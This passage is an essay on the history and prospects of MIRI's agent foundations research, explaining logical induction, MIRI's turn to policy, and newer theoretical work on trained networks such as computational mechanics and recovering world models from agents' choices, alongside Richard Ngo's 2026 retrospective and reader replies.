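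Shah and Demski disagreed partly about how vague a "vague theory" is. Shah had in mind something like existing theories of liberalism, or of why England had an industrial revolution when it did. Demski was thinking of evolutionary biology, which is much firmer.

Drawing on Shah's argument, Issa Rice defined a precise theory as one that stays reliable two or more levels away from what it directly describes, and an imprecise theory as one that stays reliable at most one level away. Manheim disagreed, arguing that every theory loses predictive power as people move away from what it describes. Physicists can move from quantum theory up to Newton's laws because they can work out how much accuracy they lose. Economists know that their model of perfectly rational agents is false, but they have some idea of how false, so they can use it to analyse a market. Manheim considered behavioural economics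 partly useless for this purpose, even though it describes people more realistically, because nobody can quantify its errors in the same way.

Manheim's test is better for a theory meant to help people judge designs. An ideal of reasoning could describe every real network inaccurately and still be useful if developers could calculate how far a given network might depart from it. None of MIRI's ideals came with such a calculation for neural networks.

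### Logical induction

Logical induction is probably the best result HRAD has produced, so it is a fair test of these doubts. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Taylor, published it in September 2016, ten months before Dewey's assessment.

They treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On day n the reasoner gives each mathematical statement φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, which is also the probability it assigns to φ. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process proves theorems one after another, and D_n is the set it has proved by day n.

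A trader is a program that looks for mispriced statements and bets on them. It has to choose its bets quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the bets must vary smoothly with the prices. Let V_n(T, w) be the worth of trader T's cash and shares on day n if w is the correct assignment of true and false to statements. Here w can be any assignment that does not contradict the theorems in D_n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader satisfies both

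inf V_n(T, w) > −∞ and sup V_n(T, w) = +∞

where the lowest and highest values range over every day and every permitted w. In words, nobody with a quick strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose a quick program lists statements that are all provable but have very long proofs, and the reasoner always prices the newest one at 0.6. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect 1, and then buy another. It never risks more than 0.6 and gains 0.4 each time, so its wealth grows without limit. A logical inductor by definition prevents this, so its price for the newest statement must approach 1, even though the proof may be years away.

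Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion, and derived many other properties from it. The price of each statement approaches a fixed value, and these values obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns, such as those in the digits of π.

It also learns to trust its own future judgments. In the long run, its current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above 70 per cent, is at least about 70 per cent. This was progress on the difficulty that Gödel's theorem creates for agents that rely on proof.

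The guarantees hold only in the limit, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, since any trader could earn only a finite amount in that time.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a price will take to come close to its final value. If a program could always calculate this, it could check the price after that time and distinguish every provable statement from every disprovable one. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic.

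This makes the criterion hard for developers to apply. The trained predictor described earlier always gives a random odd number an 8.7 per cent chance of being prime, however long the number is. If it did this forever, a trader could profit without limit by betting against primes, so the predictor would fail the criterion. But developers see only a finite number of its estimates, and no finite record can show that a system passes or fails. The theorems also concern a reasoner that keeps improving forever, whereas a network whose training has ended is fixed and limited in size.

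Developers can still look for bets that would make money from a model. If a forecasting model gives a 60 per cent chance that a dam will survive the winter and a 55 per cent chance that it won't, someone can sell the model both bets for 1.15 and pay out only 1. But this check comes from the bookmaker's argument for the axioms of probability, which people knew long before 2016. Logical induction adds a principled reason for leniency, because under it an inconsistency does not count against a limited reasoner if finding it would take an enormous calculation.

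Logical induction is a real gain in understanding, but no well-known audit of a trained model has used its criterion to pass or fail the model. In 2020 Ngo restated his disagreement with MIRI as being about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the AGIs people are worried about. Logical induction supports his scepticism that it reveals much, because it is an excellent account of the limiting case, yet nobody knows how far any particular network is from that case.

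### MIRI's change of course

MIRI increasingly described its aim as deconfusion. In a 2018 update, Soares recalled that conversations about AI risk twenty years earlier had often gone in circles. He said he was still confused about what it would take for researchers to be able to aim their first highly capable optimisers at a chosen task. By then MIRI had begun other lines of research, which it kept mostly private. At the end of 2020 it reported that these had progressed more slowly than it had hoped.

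By 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its team working on agent foundations (the usual name for HRAD and closely related work) left that year. A forum post, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, describes the new aim as stopping AGI research entirely. According to the post, MIRI's leaders expected this to fail but thought every other strategy was even less promising. The writer was troubled that the leaders put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, while Shah and Christiano, who also knew the arguments well, put it much lower.

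None of this shows that the theory doesn't exist, because people can give up on finding it in time and still think it exists. Shah had separated these questions in his exchange with Demski by attributing three beliefs to MIRI: that people can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents, that this will let them build AI systems they understand better, and that they will do it soon enough to affect real systems. He accepted the first, partly accepted the second, and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he had so little hope of managing without the theory that he worked as if there would be time. MIRI's leaders tried to gain more time instead.

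How badly the rise of neural networks hurt MIRI's programme depends on what MIRI planned to do with the theory. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that, as he understands it, MIRI was trying to build its own AGI from agent foundations. He refers readers to Wei Dai, who cited plans from about 2013 and remembered Taylor telling him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. MIRI had publicly denied that it was trying to develop AGI, and Dai's later evidence is a recollection of a private conversation. If Dai is right, MIRI once had a use for the theory that did not require explaining neural networks, and lost that use as others moved ahead.

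### Theories that have reached trained networks

Some theorists outside MIRI have done work that applies more directly to trained networks. Computational mechanics is the study of what a predictor must remember about the past to forecast as well as possible. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues used it to predict what they would find inside a network.

Shai and his colleagues generated strings of symbols from a small random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols keeps a probability for each state and updates all three by Bayes's rule. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, they fix a point in a triangle. The point moves as symbols arrive, and the places it can reach form an intricate pattern that researchers can calculate in advance. The team trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol. Using a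 simple linear projection, they found the same pattern in its internal activity.

This is close to what Soares hoped for. Researchers used a theory of sound inference to decide what to look for in a learned system, and they found it. But they knew the process's three states because they had written it themselves. Nobody knows the hidden states behind human writing, so researchers can't draw the corresponding pattern for a large language model and check whether the model matches it.

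In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that covers a much wider range of systems. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and people can recover that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts, and an agent can choose either the goal that it opens at most k times in 100 attempts or the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose the second goal when k is small and switch to the first when k reaches about 70, so the switching point shows how often the agent expects the door to open.

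The method needs only the agent's choices, so it works on a black box. It comes closer than anything in HRAD to the general theory of arbitrary agents that John Wentworth wanted. However, it assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it is given, which developers can't take for granted when they are unsure of a system's aims. It also recovers the agent's expectations but not its goals.

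In August 2026 a commenter on Ngo's retrospective named several areas of theory that seemed to have made real progress, including computational mechanics, singular learning theory (which uses geometry to study the solutions that training finds), and causal accounts of what an agent is. The commenter said none was ready to use in practical AI systems. Ngo replied that none of this work had come from the prosaic approach, and that he would count some of it as agent foundations.

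### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo's verdict is one participant's view, but his history is a reason to take it seriously. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and took it up only around 2024. By August 2026 he considered it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, and the only part he would promote without reservation. He noted that he could be accused of promoting his own field, since he now works on it.

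Ngo concedes that Christiano's forecast has held up. AGI is much closer, and in his view researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. But he thinks Christiano was wrong to treat prosaic alignment and understanding intelligence as alternatives. Developers might build an AGI without understanding intelligence, and other people who do understand it might then use that knowledge to align the AGI. Ngo now works on agent foundations for this reason, and the 2017 argument about judgement requires the same use of theory.

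Ngo also criticizes the rival approach's record. WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the web, attracted several researchers who wanted to work on alignment, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Ngo describes it as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has disputed how much alignment techniques contributed to that success. Even if Ngo is right that the rival approach had bad side effects, that doesn't show that theory will work.

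One reader, whose early result MIRI built on in its work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, called agent foundations an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems people are now developing. Another expected intelligence to be too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and thought studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant.

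The reply to the second reader was that physics and life also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. People can't easily tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it applies equally to a subject that really is messy. Someone else pointed out that only a few academics and MIRI had ever seriously tried to find a theory of good reasoning, while far more effort had gone into improving deep learning.

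There was also a worry that a deep insight into reasoning might speed up AI development as much as alignment. One commenter suggested that expected utility theory had already sped up AI development by giving reinforcement learning a meaningful idea of reward. Demski had granted years earlier that the knowledge needed to align systems with high confidence could also make them more capable.

In another exchange, a commenter argued that many sciences could not develop until there were machines to study, and gave the example of thermodynamics, which came more than a century after steam engines. Someone replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier research into heat, but agreed that the science had also depended on engineering, and described Black as more an experimenter than a theorist. On either account, the people who worked out the theory of heat had something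 to measure. In 2017, MIRI's theorists had no machine that could reason about long plans, but anyone who takes up the subject now can test their ideas on systems that do.
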